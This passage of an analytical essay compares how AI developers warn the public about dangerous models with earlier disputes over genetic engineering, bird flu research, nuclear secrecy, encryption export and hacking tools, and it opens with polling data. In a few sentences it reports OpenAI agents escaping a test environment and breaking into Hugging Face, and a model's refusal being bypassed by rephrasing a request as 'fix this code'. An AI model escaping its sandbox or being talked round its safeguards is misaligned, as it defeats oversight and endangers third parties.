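| Quinnipiac: AI will do more harm than good in daily life | 44% (April 2025) | 55% (mid-March 2026) |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center: AI's effect on the US will be negative | 41.9% (February–March 2026) | 39.5% (June–July 2026) |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center: oppose new data centres in own area | 48.9% (February–March 2026) | 60.6% (June–July 2026) |
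| Fox News: unfavourable opinion of AI | None given | 54% (17–20 April 2026) |
| Reuters/Ipsos: AI has a negative effect on society | 36% (August 2026) | 39% (September 2026) |

Opinion of AI was already worsening before Anthropic announced Mythos, so the Fox News result alone isn't enough to show that Mythos turned people against AI. Quinnipiac found that opinion worsened by 11 points in the 11 months before the announcement. At that rate, two polls four months apart would have differed by about four points even without the announcement. Gallup (2026) also found that Americans cooled towards AI in 2026 after two years of warming to it, but a yearly survey can't tie the change to any one event.

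The Annenberg panel shows no sign that Mythos alarmed people in general. The share expecting AI to be bad for the country fell slightly, possibly by chance. Following the same individuals gives a 95% confidence interval from a fall of 5.1 points to a rise of 2.3, so a large rise is unlikely. People didn't report hearing more about AI either, with 78% having heard at least a moderate amount in the first round and 76% in the second. The panel could detect a real change, since opposition to local data centres rose by nearly 12 points. Sandman would probably not be surprised by that increase, because companies put data centres near people's homes without asking, and the neighbours may get noise and higher bills.

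The panel still can't rule out that the Mythos announcement had an effect. It might have frightened some people and reassured others that Anthropic was being careful. Any effect could also have faded by June or been hidden by other news. And the question was so broad that someone could become much more worried about hacking and still expect AI to be good for the country because of its medical uses.

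The three-point rise in the Reuters/Ipsos poll is weaker evidence. The September poll had 1,277 respondents, and if the August one was about as large, chance alone could produce a difference of nearly four points in either direction. In those weeks, an Anthropic researcher also resigned with a warning about human extinction, and Amodei called for a slower pace. About 69% of respondents said they had followed the news of AI companies calling for a slowdown, which shows that the message reached people but doesn't show what they thought of it.

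A better study would interview a fresh random sample every day, so that some people answered in the week before an announcement and others in the week after. It would ask specifically about hacking, and whether the person had heard the news. The developer is better placed than outside pollsters to time such a survey because it knows when an announcement is coming. Anthropic, which has paid for a survey of nearly 52,000 people, could have an independent pollster start before its next warning and publish the results whatever they were. A leak like the one in March would spoil the comparison, since some people interviewed before the announcement would already have heard the news.

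### A vague claim rewritten

Suppose a company announces that its model "has found thousands of severe flaws in software that billions of people use". A reader can't tell how many of the flaws anyone has checked, whether her own computer has them, or what to do about them. The company could instead write something like this (all figures are invented):

> Our model reported 8,000 separate flaws in 300 open-source programs and rated all of them severe. Independent reviewers checked a random sample of 400 reports and found that 40 (10%) described flaws that do not exist, 160 (40%) described real but less serious flaws, and 200 (50%) described severe ones. If the other reports are similar, there are between 3,600 and 4,400 severe flaws. Maintainers have fixed 900 of them so far. The programs run mainly on web servers and home routers. We recommend that people who run web servers install the updates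 on our list this week, and that people with home routers turn on automatic updates and replace any router its maker no longer supports. You do not need to change your passwords. We do not know whether anyone else has found these flaws, how many would work against a well-defended network, or when maintainers will fix the rest. We will publish new figures on the first of each month.

Reviewers checked a random sample of 400 of the 8,000 reports and found that half were severe. A sample of that size has a margin of error of about five percentage points, so between 45% and 55% of the 8,000 are probably severe. The calculation works only because the reviewers chose reports at random. A company that wants its reviewers to start with the worst flaws, as Anthropic did, could still set aside a few hundred random reports for checking.

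*The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) suggests that developers would lose little trust by admitting uncertainty. In five experiments with 5,780 people, including one on the BBC News website, telling people that a figure was uncertain lowered their trust only slightly. The loss came mostly from vague statements that the true figure might be higher or lower, and giving a range of numbers reduced trust less.

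*Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum and colleagues, 2015) combined the results of 248 samples, mostly from health research, and found that frightening messages changed behaviour more when they also told people they could do something about the danger. This supports including instructions in warnings. The messages also worked better for one-off actions than for repeated ones, which is a reason to ask people to turn on automatic updates rather than to keep their software up to date themselves.

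The rewritten version is about five times as long as most people will read, and a journalist may still reduce it to "thousands of severe flaws", although that headline would now be accurate. A list of affected programs could help attackers, so the company should name only those that already have an update. The research on uncertain figures and health messages did not involve AI companies, which people trust unusually little, so its findings may not apply to them. A developer could test this by showing the two versions to randomly chosen readers and checking a week later who could say how many flaws people had confirmed, and who had updated their router.

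## Comparisons with genetic engineering and bird flu research

Biologists had to announce dangers in their own work long before AI companies did. In 1974 a group of them asked their colleagues to put off certain genetic experiments until someone had assessed the risks. In 2011 two laboratories altered bird flu so that it could spread between ferrets, and a US advisory board asked them to leave key details out of their papers. People who want AI developers to slow down often cite the events of 1974 as proof that rivals can agree to stop. How far either case applies to AI depends on five questions:

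- Who held the capability? A few people who know one another can agree on a pause more easily than hundreds of competitors.
- How easily could others copy it? A pause buys little time if copying is cheap.
- Could people contain its use? A dangerous organism may do no harm in a sealed laboratory.
- Who gained from publication? People who profit from going ahead have a reason to play down the danger.
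- Who could enforce a pause? A voluntary one ends when somebody important ignores it.

### The moratorium of 1974

Scientists make recombinant DNA by joining DNA from different organisms. By 1974 they had put frog and fruit fly DNA into *E. coli*, a bacterium whose relatives live in the human gut. Some worried that altered bacteria might escape and pass their new genes to germs that cause disease.

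In a 1974 letter to *Science*, *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, Berg, Baltimore, Boyer and colleagues asked researchers everywhere to put off two types of experiment. One type would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins. The other would join DNA from animal viruses, including ones that cause cancer, to DNA that can multiply inside bacteria. The eleven signatories, led by Paul Berg of Stanford University, also asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds much of America's medical research, to set up an advisory committee. They acknowledged that their concern rested on "potential rather than demonstrated risk" and that a pause would delay some worthwhile science.

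The letter was more precise than the AI announcements of 2026. It named the experiments to avoid, called for an international meeting early the next year, and said the pause should last until scientists had evaluated the hazards better or found adequate ways to stop the molecules spreading. Anthropic and OpenAI never said what test would end their restrictions. Many scientists protested against the letter, but everyone observed the moratorium, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*.

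### Asilomar

The meeting opened on 24 February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast. Cobb (2025), in *Money and murder*, counts about 150 people there, mostly American scientists, along with officials, company representatives and 16 journalists. One of the journalists, Michael Rogers, recalls contentious sessions in the Los Angeles Times' *DNA scientists once halted their own apocalyptic research* (2023), and an unspoken fear that Congress would write much harsher rules if the scientists failed to write their own. The scientists approved their guidelines with hours to spare. Capron, another participant, told Michigan Public (2025) that although danger was the reason for the meeting, most of those present were excited about doing the work.

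Participants at the Asilomar conference agreed that most of the research should resume, with precautions that matched the estimated risk. *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975) set out four levels of precaution. At the lowest, researchers had to wear laboratory coats and could not eat, drink or smoke at work. At the highest, they had to work behind air locks and shower on the way out. For moderate and high risks, they also had to use weakened bacteria that could barely multiply outside the laboratory, so that any that escaped would probably die out. The participants postponed a few experiments, including any with toxin genes or with DNA from highly dangerous germs.

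The scientists admitted that their risk estimates were partly guesswork, so they began with strict rules and planned to change them as they learned more.

NIH turned these recommendations into federal guidelines in June 1976. It was not a regulator, but any institution that wanted federal research money had to comply. Private companies did not have to, though Rogers thinks the guidelines influenced them indirectly because companies relied on publicly funded science for new ideas.

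### The dispute in Cambridge

On 23 June 1976, the day NIH issued its guidelines, the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, held a public hearing on Harvard's plan for a recombinant DNA laboratory. Mayor Alfred Vellucci warned of "monsters" and invoked Dr. Frankenstein. The Harvard Crimson's *Testing ‘God’s Law’* reports that local students opened the hearing by singing "This Land Is Your Land", and that a former professor remembered one city official dressed as the American flag.

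After a second hearing on 7 July, the council voted 5–4 for a three-month moratorium on the experiments that NIH considered more dangerous, according to Science for the People's *Current Opinion*. The council also asked for a Cambridge Experimentation Review Board. Some people wanted the board to be made up of supporters and opponents, with a few neutral citizens. The city manager rejected that idea in a letter to the council (City of Cambridge, 1976) because he expected it to create antagonism. He chose residents with no scientific stake in the outcome. The Observer's *When the Future Came to City Hall* (2026) lists a nurse, a nun, an engineer and a former mayor among them.

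The eight members heard evidence for months, and the council extended the moratorium while they worked. In January 1977 they recommended that the research go ahead under special guidelines. Vellucci asked for another 90 days of moratorium and got 30, according to Dalton's Crimson article *DNA, Eventually*. The council adopted the board's recommendations in February, after voting down Vellucci's proposal for a complete ban. The city's rules went further than the federal ones. For example, the committees that oversaw the research had to include representatives of laboratory technicians, who would probably be among the first to catch anything that escaped.

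Cambridge Day calls this the country's first local ordinance on genetic experiments and credits the dispute with the city's biotechnology boom. The Observer article argues that companies settled in Cambridge because they knew what the rules were. Clear rules may have helped, but Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology were already there, and an industry might have grown from their research anyway.

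### What calmed the public

Berg (2004), in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*, thought the scientists working on recombinant DNA earned the public's trust by raising the alarm themselves, even though doing so set back their own work, and by letting reporters watch them argue. He thought they would have faced suspicion if someone else had exposed the risk.

The quarrel in Cambridge began more than a year after Asilomar. In March 1977 protesters disrupted a meeting at the National Academy of Sciences by singing "We shall not be cloned", and Congress was considering two bills to regulate the research. That month the television journalist Jim Lehrer asked Berg whether he regretted speaking out. Distillations' *An Absolute Good?* quotes his reply that he had "tried to beg off answering such hypothetical questions", though he thought speaking out had been right at the time. Berg's openness probably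 protected the scientists from accusations of a cover-up, but it didn't end the fear and may have started some of it.

Years without an accident probably did more to ease concern about recombinant DNA. Berg and Singer wrote in *The recombinant DNA controversy* (1995) that scientists had done millions of experiments without any documented harm to public health. Officials had relaxed the rules so far that most of the work was unregulated, good high schools were teaching it, and Congress had not passed restrictive legislation. Berg and Singer concluded that the people who had seen no risk in 1975 were right.

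Genetic engineering's good safety record does not mean that the 1974 moratorium was foolish. Nobody had this evidence at the time, and scientists lost only about seven months on a limited set of experiments before Asilomar. The first safe years could have been due to the precautions. But the record stayed good after officials relaxed the precautions, which is better evidence that the original danger was small.

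### What Asilomar left out

Critics complain that participants in the Asilomar conference ignored biological weapons, the ethics of altering human genes, and the effects of engineered crops on the environment. Berg and Singer replied that the organisers deliberately left out ethical and legal questions because time was short and such uses were still remote. One of the four non-scientists at the meeting later brought many of its leaders back to Asilomar to discuss it. He wrote in *The Asilomar conference and its lessons for the regulation of gene-editing* (Genetic Literacy Project, 2015) that they agreed the original meeting had succeeded only because it limited itself to safety.

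That is a good defence of the agenda, but it also limits what we can learn from the meeting. Asilomar showed that experts could agree on how to handle bacteria, but it gives much less reason to think they could agree on who should control a technology or share in its profits. Even the safety discussion was untidy. Fredrickson (1991), in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*, quotes Philippe Kourilsky's memory that people discussed some basic questions "in great disorder" and never confronted others.

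Stanford applied for a patent on the basic techniques in November 1974, during the moratorium. The inventors, Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer, had both signed the letter calling for the moratorium, and Boyer helped found the biotechnology company Genentech in 1976. This complicates Berg's account of scientists acting against their own interests, but it doesn't show that Cohen and Boyer's concern was insincere, since the patent would have been worth little if the technique had caused an epidemic.

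### Bird flu in 2011 and 2012

H5N1 is a bird flu virus that rarely spreads between people. In 2011, two laboratories each made a form of it that could spread between ferrets, which researchers use to study how flu might behave in people. Ron Fouchier led the laboratory at Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka led the one at the University of Wisconsin–Madison. Both teams wanted to know how a natural virus might become more dangerous. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) had funded both projects.

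In December the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), which advises the US government on research that could also do harm, recommended publishing the two papers without key details. It feared terrorism and an accidental release, according to CIDRAP News' *NSABB reverses recommendation on H5N1 studies* (2012). Selected scientists would still get the full versions. Many flu researchers objected to the recommendation, as did Fouchier and Kawaoka, who went along with it anyway. In January flu researchers called for a voluntary pause in such work, initially for two months.

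The journals *Science* and *Nature* agreed to cut the papers if the government found a way to share the missing parts with researchers who needed them. But in February a World Health Organization meeting favoured publishing the papers in full. The board's chair, Paul Keim, attended and was disappointed, according to Scientific American's *Research on Highly Contagious Avian Flu Now Likely to Be Published*.

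On 30 March the NSABB considered revised versions of the papers and reversed its position. It voted unanimously to publish Kawaoka's paper in full. The NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) records a vote of 12 to 6 for publishing the data, methods and conclusions of Fouchier's paper after further revision. Both papers had appeared by the end of June.

#### How the danger changed in the telling

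According to the online timeline *H5N1*, Scientific American treated Fouchier's bird flu research as a public-health matter in September 2011, while New Scientist stressed how easily someone could engineer a pandemic. The board's recommendation that December gave official support to New Scientist's alarming account.

In January Kawaoka wrote in Nature that his virus had not killed any ferrets and was no more dangerous than the fairly mild pandemic strain of 2009. By March both teams had revised their papers. NIH attributed the board's reversal to "new and clarified information" in the revisions, along with advice from flu experts, unpublished data on the disease and security information. Scientific American's *Biosecurity Board Recommends Publication of Mutant-Flu Studies* reports that Kawaoka thought he had persuaded the board by explaining how few mutations circulating viruses would need.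 That explanation made the papers more useful for monitoring wild viruses but made the natural threat sound worse.

The board may have corrected an overreaction, or the researchers may have played down the danger in order to publish. Outsiders could not easily tell which, because some of the evidence was unpublished or confidential.

On 28 July 2026 the US government published a policy that prohibits experiments like Fouchier's and Kawaoka's, according to *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research* (Wain-Hobson, 2026). Wain-Hobson, who writes for Biosafety Now, which campaigns against such research, welcomed the ban. The policy doesn't quite contradict the 2012 decision, because the viruses already existed when the board saw the papers, and the board could only decide what to publish.

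### The test applied

| | Recombinant DNA, 1974–77 | Bird flu, 2011–12 | AI models that exploit software flaws, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who held the capability | Several research groups, mostly at universities | Two laboratories | A few large companies |
| How easily others could copy it | Easily, for trained biologists | With difficulty, but more easily with the full papers | At great cost, until someone publishes a comparable open-weight model |
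| Could people contain its use | Yes, with sealed laboratories and weakened bacteria | The virus, yes, unless it escaped; the method, no | Partly, while the model stays on its developer's computers |
| Who gained from publication | Researchers, and soon biotechnology companies | The researchers, and health officials if the findings helped them monitor flu | Developers, customers and defenders |
| Who could enforce a pause | Public funders, for the groups they paid | Public funders and journals | Governments, but only with powers that many of them lack |

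Bird flu research is the closer match for the announcements about Mythos and Astra, because the developers had already built the models when they warned the public, and were deciding who could use the models. The 1974 moratorium on some genetic engineering experiments came before anyone had done them, so it is more like the recent proposals to limit training, such as the common threshold suggested by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

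### What carries over

In both genetic engineering and bird flu research, the people who understood the danger best also wanted the work to continue. AI developers have the same conflict of interest, with far more money at stake. Cambridge partly solved this problem by having experts argue in front of residents, who then made a recommendation. The Observer article proposes citizens' assemblies on AI in town halls and libraries.

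An assembly could sensibly advise a city on how its schools or clinics use AI. It would have much less influence over a model like Mythos. Cambridge could set rules for a laboratory within the city limits, but no city can protect its residents by regulating only the models that local companies train.

People also disputed the benefits of the bird flu research. Its supporters expected it to help health officials spot dangerous changes in wild viruses, but years might pass before it led to a successful warning. AI developers' claims that their models help defenders are easier to check, because software maintainers can count the flaws they have repaired.

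The NSABB had good reason to reverse its recommendation when it received new information, but anyone who had believed the first recommendation had to accept the second partly on trust. Anthropic has a similar problem with Mythos, because reviewers have lowered many of the severity ratings behind its original claims. The Asilomar scientists handled this better by saying at the start that their estimates would change and that the precautions should change with them. An AI developer could do the same in its first announcement, so that a later correction would look less like a retreat.

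### What doesn't carry over

In 1975 recombinant DNA had no practical application, so pausing research did not deprive customers of anything. AI developers lose revenue while they delay a model's release, and their rivals may gain it.

Public money also gave officials a simple way to enforce the NIH guidelines. A university that ignored them could lose its grants, but Anthropic and OpenAI don't need grants to train models. The US government still suspended Claude Fable 5 in June, but it had set no standard in advance, whereas the NIH guidelines specified which precautions each experiment required.

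AI models are also harder to contain. Biologists can use bacteria that die outside the laboratory, but models have no real equivalent. The nearest is safeguards trained into a model, which users with a copy of its parameters can often remove. Developers can run a model in an isolated test environment, much as biologists use a sealed room, but in July OpenAI's agents got out of theirs and broke into Hugging Face.

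The small number of laboratories is the weakest of the usual contrasts, because few companies can train the most powerful models either. The greater difference is in the effect of the technology spreading. Schoolchildren now do genetic engineering experiments that scientists once postponed, which is harmless only because the early fears turned out to be wrong, whereas the spread of AI models will not be harmless if they really are dangerous.

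### Who uses the comparisons

Researchers worried about AI became interested in Asilomar early. Katja Grace wrote a long case study of it for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. In 2017 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of AI, held a conference at Asilomar to draft principles for the field. Harvard International Review's *The Asilomar Conference and Contemporary AI Controversies* says the choice of location was no coincidence. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking for a pause in training the largest models.

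Blue and Hogan (2024) argue that the institute copied Asilomar's faults too. They object to an invitation-only meeting at which experts write the principles, followed by a pause so that experts can write the rules. Critics of Asilomar made much the same complaint in the 1970s. The federal guidelines were ready by the time Cambridge held its first public hearing, in June 1976.

The comparison returned in the autumn of 2026, after Dario Amodei called for a slower pace. *What the AI race can learn from a historic pause in scientific* (Fountain, 2026), a public radio report, presented Asilomar as a solution to a collective action problem in which nobody wants to slow down unless everyone does. El Español's *Moratorias a la ciencia* (2026) welcomed Amodei's proposal but pointed out that such warnings used to come from scientists and now come from the heads of large technology companies. The contrast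 is fair, although the patent shows that scientists could have commercial interests too.

Mint's *AI has gotten away without the self-restraints that scientists employ* uses a newer example. In December 2024, a group of scientists warned in Science against creating mirror life, organisms whose molecules are mirror images of those in nature. Immune systems and antibiotics might not recognise mirror bacteria. Kate Adamala, the lead author according to Mint, had been working towards a mirror cell with a large public grant and gave up the work.

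Mint credits that moratorium's success to five conditions:

1. The researchers agreed that nobody could contain the harm.
2. No commercial money had gone into the dangerous work.
3. The field was small enough to coordinate.
4. No government was racing to get there first.
5. The pioneers were willing to abandon their own work.

AI in 2026 did not clearly meet any of these conditions, except perhaps the third if one counts only the leading developers. But Mint may be too strict in suggesting that a pause needs all five. The 1974 moratorium held even though Stanford was seeking a patent and the pioneers intended to resume their work. They had to stop for only a few months, whereas the mirror-life researchers gave up their goal. The 1974 case therefore offers some hope for a short, specific pause in AI, but very little for a permanent one.

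#### What participants think

Rogers, who watched the scientists argue at Asilomar, thinks AI is a harder problem than genetic engineering. He wrote in 2023 that private companies do much of the research and are harder to regulate than universities, and that politicians would probably write the rules. He was still fairly relaxed, because he thought AI could not cause human extinction without becoming conscious, which he expected to take a long time. That looks less reassuring after the attack on Hugging Face, in which OpenAI's agents took serious unauthorised actions, whether or not they were conscious.

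In 2004, Berg himself doubted that a meeting like Asilomar would work for disputes over stem cells, gene therapy and engineered crops. He thought the scientists at Asilomar had succeeded because they acted before an entrenched opposition formed. He expected a similar meeting to fail where economic self-interest or deep conflicts over values got in the way, and AI now has both.

Bird flu comes up less often, and flu specialists draw opposite lessons from research on dangerous viruses. Wain-Hobson (2026), in *Academics, it’s so simple. Do no harm*, points out that university review boards and the treaty against biological weapons did not stop laboratories from adapting bird flu. He wants governments, not companies or academics, to take responsibility for preventing AI-designed pathogens. He also doubts that AI is very good at designing pathogens yet. In one project, researchers built 285 AI-designed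 genomes for a virus that infects bacteria, and only 16 worked.

Wendy Barclay, who studies infectious disease at Imperial College London, fears that total bans on work with viruses would hinder well-meaning scientists but barely affect anyone malicious. Pickover reports in *Bird flu poses bigger pandemic threat than AI-generated virus* that Barclay and her Imperial colleagues also opposed a blanket ban on AI because it would "drive everything underground". That is a real risk for work that needs only a small laboratory, but less of a risk for training the largest AI models, because a data centre that draws as much electricity as a city is hard to hide.

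## Comparisons with nuclear secrets, encryption and hacking tools

Biologists can contain a dangerous organism in a sealed room, but nobody can contain a fact or a computer program once other people have it. Physicists, cryptographers and security researchers have all argued over whether to publish such things, and both sides of the AI debate cite those arguments. The five questions that had different answers for genetic engineering and bird flu research have different answers again in these cases.

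### Szilard's attempt to keep fission secret

In 1933 Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist, realised that a nuclear chain reaction might be possible. If a particle that struck an atom's nucleus released two more, each of those could strike another nucleus, and the energy released would grow very quickly. He patented the idea, persuaded the British government to keep the patent secret, and in 1935 proposed that physicists share dangerous results only with colleagues in a few countries. According to Weart's *Scientists with a secret*, leading British physicists thought the reaction unworkable, and they were right about the form Szilard then had in mind. They also suspected that he wanted money from the patent. Anthropic's critics made similar complaints about Mythos.

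In January 1939, Szilard heard that researchers had split the uranium nucleus. He asked Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, to keep work on fission secret, and Fermi answered, "Nuts!" Szilard later recalled that both men wanted to be conservative, which to Fermi meant playing down an unlikely danger and to Szilard meant assuming the danger was real. When OpenAI announced that it could not rule out the Critical level for Astra, it reasoned much as Szilard had.

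On 2 February Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot, whose team in Paris was working on the same problem. Szilard recalled in *The Intellectual Migration* telling Joliot that nobody should publish if fission turned out to release neutrons, the particles that could keep a chain reaction going. Weart describes a more tentative letter, in which Szilard wrote that perhaps physicists should take steps, and that he would send a cable if they agreed on any. When no cable came for weeks, the French assumed that Szilard had dropped the idea, and in March they published the finding that fission does release neutrons.

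Fermi and Szilard had found the same thing and asked their journal to delay printing it. On 31 March Szilard's friends cabled a proper plan to Paris. Physicists would submit papers as usual, to secure credit for their discoveries, but journals would delay printing them. Meanwhile, laboratories in America, Britain, France and Denmark would exchange manuscripts. Prominent British physicists and several American laboratories agreed.

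Joliot's team replied that the proposal was "very reasonable but comes too late". They disliked secrecy, doubted that everyone would comply, and needed to publish first to raise money for nuclear power. They had also seen a news release that wrongly credited Americans with already announcing the key result. In *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, the US government's official account, Smyth instead attributes the refusal to a letter in an American journal. In both accounts, the French refused partly because they thought others had already made results public.

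On 22 April the French team published an estimate of three to four neutrons per fission (the true figure is about 2.5), which convinced many physicists that a chain reaction was a real possibility. Scientists in Britain and Germany alerted their governments, and both countries began official research.

#### The second attempt

Secrecy worked better in 1940, after war had broken out in Europe. The US government left the matter to the physicists. Gregory Breit of the University of Wisconsin wrote to journal editors, who agreed to send him papers on fission that they were unsure about publishing. His committee decided which ones to hold back and circulated those to a limited number of researchers. Breit expected to publish them eventually, with their original dates. Smyth stresses that the arrangement was purely voluntary. According to APS News (2024), the army said in 1946 that it wanted to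 make useful research available again where this would not endanger national security.

Withholding one result may have greatly hindered German reactor research. A reactor of the kind these physicists planned needs a moderator, a material that slows neutrons down without absorbing many of them. Fermi and a graduate student, Herbert Anderson, found that carbon absorbs very few. Fermi lost his temper when Szilard asked him not to publish the figure, but he kept it secret at the request of George Pegram, a senior colleague. Later that year German scientists mismeasured carbon's absorption and rejected it as a moderator. They turned instead to a rare form of hydrogen, but never got enough of it.

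Weart thinks publication could conceivably have changed the course of the war. That is hard to establish, since a German reactor would still have been a long way from a bomb. But the example shows that a delay can be useful even when rivals already know the general idea.

### The hydrogen bomb article

In 1979 *The Progressive*, a small left-wing magazine, prepared to publish an article by Howard Morland on how a hydrogen bomb works. Morland had no security clearance and had worked out the design from public sources, visits to weapons plants and interviews. Under US law, information about nuclear weapon design is "born secret", no matter who comes up with it, so the government asked a court to block the article.

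On 28 March Judge Warren (1979), in *United States v. Progressive, Inc*, barred *The Progressive* from publishing the technical details. He thought the article might help a medium-sized country avoid dead ends, though it would not let just anyone make a weapon. "One does not build a hydrogen bomb in the basement," he wrote, because it takes a large industry and many skilled people. He gave the example of French physicists in the late 1930s, who had overlooked a simple point about chain reactions that nobody corrected for about a year. Warren conceded that other countries might well get the bomb eventually, but wrote that sometimes "time itself may be very important".

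The judge mainly argued that wrongly silencing the magazine would damage press freedom, which people could repair later, while wrongly letting it publish might result in nuclear war. Supporters of holding back AI models reason in the same way. But this argument leaves out how likely each mistake is, so a judge with a terrible enough outcome in mind could use it to suppress almost anything.

The ban lasted about six months. In September a newspaper in Madison, Wisconsin, printed a letter on the subject by Chuck Hansen, a computer programmer who collected information about nuclear weapons as a hobby. The government then dropped its case, as Middle Tennessee State University's *United States v. Progressive, Inc* recounts, and Morland's article came out in November. The magazine claimed in *Wrestling with Leviathan* that more than 25 publications and broadcasts had already stated at least one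 of the three concepts the government wanted to protect. But the government's concern was that Morland had put them together, which weakens the magazine's point.

The lawsuit also revealed information. Scientists at a government laboratory complained that officials' sworn statements had confirmed that Morland's design was broadly correct, which readers could not otherwise have known.

### Why uranium helped and software doesn't

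Nobody has publicly traced any country's hydrogen bomb to Morland's article. One reason is that a design is only a small part of what it takes to build a weapon. A hydrogen bomb needs a fission bomb to set it off, and a fission bomb needs either plutonium made in a reactor or uranium rich in the isotope U-235. Natural uranium is only about 0.7% U-235, and separating it takes a large plant. The wartime American bomb project cost about $2 billion and employed more than 100,000 people at its peak. Inspectors can look for such plants and keep track of the material, so preventing the spread of nuclear weapons never depended only on keeping designs secret.

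Software has no such barrier. Once someone has written an exploit, anyone with a copy can run it repeatedly on an ordinary computer. Copying a model's parameters also costs almost nothing, but running a model the size of Mythos requires expensive chips, and training one requires far more of them.

Advanced chips are the closest thing AI has to enriched uranium and the best argument for the nuclear comparison, because few factories can make them and a government can restrict their sale. But companies buy them in huge numbers for harmless purposes, so an inspector learns much less from finding a data centre than from finding a secret enrichment plant. Restricting chips also does nothing about models that people have already downloaded.

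### Encryption as a munition

In June 1991 Phil Zimmermann, a programmer in Colorado, released a free encryption program called PGP (Pretty Good Privacy). Each user has a public key, which anyone can use to lock a message to them, and a secret key, which is the only one that can unlock it. Zimmermann hurried the release because senators were considering a bill that urged communications companies to make sure the government could read people's messages. A friend posted PGP on computer networks, and it soon spread abroad.

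The United States then classed strong encryption as a munition, and exporting it without a licence was a crime. Federal investigators began looking into Zimmermann in 1993 and dropped the case in January 1996 without charging him or explaining why. By then MIT Press had printed PGP's source code as a book, because the government did not restrict the export of books. Volunteers abroad later scanned the printed code of a newer version and rebuilt the program.

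American companies could usually export only products with short keys, often of 40 bits. A 40-bit key has about a trillion possible values. In 1997 Ian Goldberg, a student at Berkeley, found such a key in three and a half hours with about 250 computers. Each extra bit doubles the work, so a 128-bit key would have taken him about 3 × 10^26 times as long. Foreign customers had little reason to buy the weak American version. In 1999 researchers at George Washington University counted 805 encryption products from 35 other countries.

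In January 2000 the Commerce Department let companies sell strong encryption to most of the world after a single technical review. It did so partly because companies were losing sales and because online shopping needs encryption. The government was also losing in court, where appeals judges found in 1999 that the export rules violated the free speech of Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician who wanted to publish an encryption program. The court agreed to hear the case again, but the government changed the rules before the rehearing.

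Export restrictions on encryption hurt defenders long after the restrictions ended. In 2015 researchers found that attackers could still trick many websites and browsers into using the old export-grade keys, which by then were easy to break.

#### The same tool on Fable 5

The government also used export controls to restrict Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, writes that the disputes of the 1990s settled that officials can control code. Policy roughly followed that view, though the Supreme Court never decided how far free speech limits this power. Hoefer thinks the new difficulty is that the rules cover the transfer of a particular item, such as a file, whereas Fable 5 is a service that people use over the internet.

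PGP left the country as a complete program, but Fable 5's parameters stayed on computers that Anthropic controlled, and foreign customers received only the model's answers. Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models*, by the law firm Mayer Brown, explains why the order's legal basis was uncertain. The Commerce Department had published opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of software is not an export. Congress was considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, which suggests that some legislators thought it had none. One of Anthropic's customers, a company with employees in Canada, sued to overturn the order.

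Export controls were a poor legal fit for Fable 5, but they worked far better on it than on PGP. Investigators could not take back any copies of PGP, while Anthropic switched Fable 5 off for everyone on the day it received the letter. Export controls are therefore strong while a model stays with its developer, but weak once someone has published its parameters.

The restrictions also differed in procedure. The encryption rules covered a whole category of products, so companies could read them in advance and campaign against them, whereas the department restricted Fable 5 with a letter to one company. Programmable Mutter's *What the Anthropic fight says about AI regulation* objects to the discretion this gives the president's officials, and points out that Anthropic had supported using national security powers to control AI.

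Some security researchers saw a parallel with the treatment of encryption in the 1990s. Katie Moussouris, who heads Luta Security, was apparently the only outside expert to read Amazon's report on Fable 5. In a statement that Mowshowitz reproduces in *The Once And Future Fable #3*, she says the model refused to review code for security problems but complied when Amazon's researchers asked it to "fix this code". The researchers then turned its repairs into test scripts, partly by hand. Moussouris felt like printing T-shirts with that request on the front and "this shirt is a munition" on the back, similar to the shirts printed with encryption code that programmers wore in the 1990s.

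The joke works because repairing code, like encrypting e-mail, is mostly a way to protect oneself. The comparison fits the underlying model's other abilities much less well. A criminal can use PGP to make police work harder, but not to break into a hospital's computers, which someone could do with exploits written by a model. A method of breaking encryption, which many people wrongly thought Anthropic had found in November 2026, would also be a weapon, and the case of PGP is little help in deciding how to handle one.

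### The alarm over SATAN

SATAN, short for Security Administrator Tool for Analyzing Networks, was a free program that checked networks for about ten well-known weaknesses and explained how to fix them. Its creators, Dan Farmer and Wietse Venema, thought administrators should look at their own systems as an intruder would. They announced that they would release it on 5 April 1995.

An intruder could use the program to scan other people's networks just as easily, and this took little skill because the program ran in a web browser. Newspapers quoted people who compared the release to handing out guns or rocket launchers. Farmer and his employer, Silicon Graphics, parted ways over the program before it came out.

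Defenders had a short time to prepare. Two days before the release, CERT, a federally funded centre for computer emergencies at Carnegie Mellon University, published advice on which weaknesses to close. Other programmers wrote tools that warned administrators when someone scanned their systems with SATAN.

The disaster predicted for SATAN's release in 1995 didn't happen. Reports of security incidents to CERT rose by 75% in 1994, from 1,334 to 2,340, and by 3% in 1995, to 2,412. These figures include only incidents that victims noticed and reported, but a wave of break-ins should still have raised them. Scanners like SATAN later became ordinary tools for security teams.

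But defenders gained less than Farmer had hoped. In late 1996 he scanned about 1,700 prominent websites, including those of banks and newspapers, and found potentially serious weaknesses in roughly two-thirds of them. Their owners could have found many of the same problems with a free program that had been famous for more than a year.

### How coordinated disclosure began

SATAN looked for known weaknesses, but researchers were also arguing about what to do with new ones. CERT, which the Pentagon's research agency set up in 1988 after a self-copying program disabled thousands of computers, took reports privately and usually published nothing until the software's maker had a fix. Many researchers complained that makers therefore felt no pressure and left flaws unfixed for months or years.

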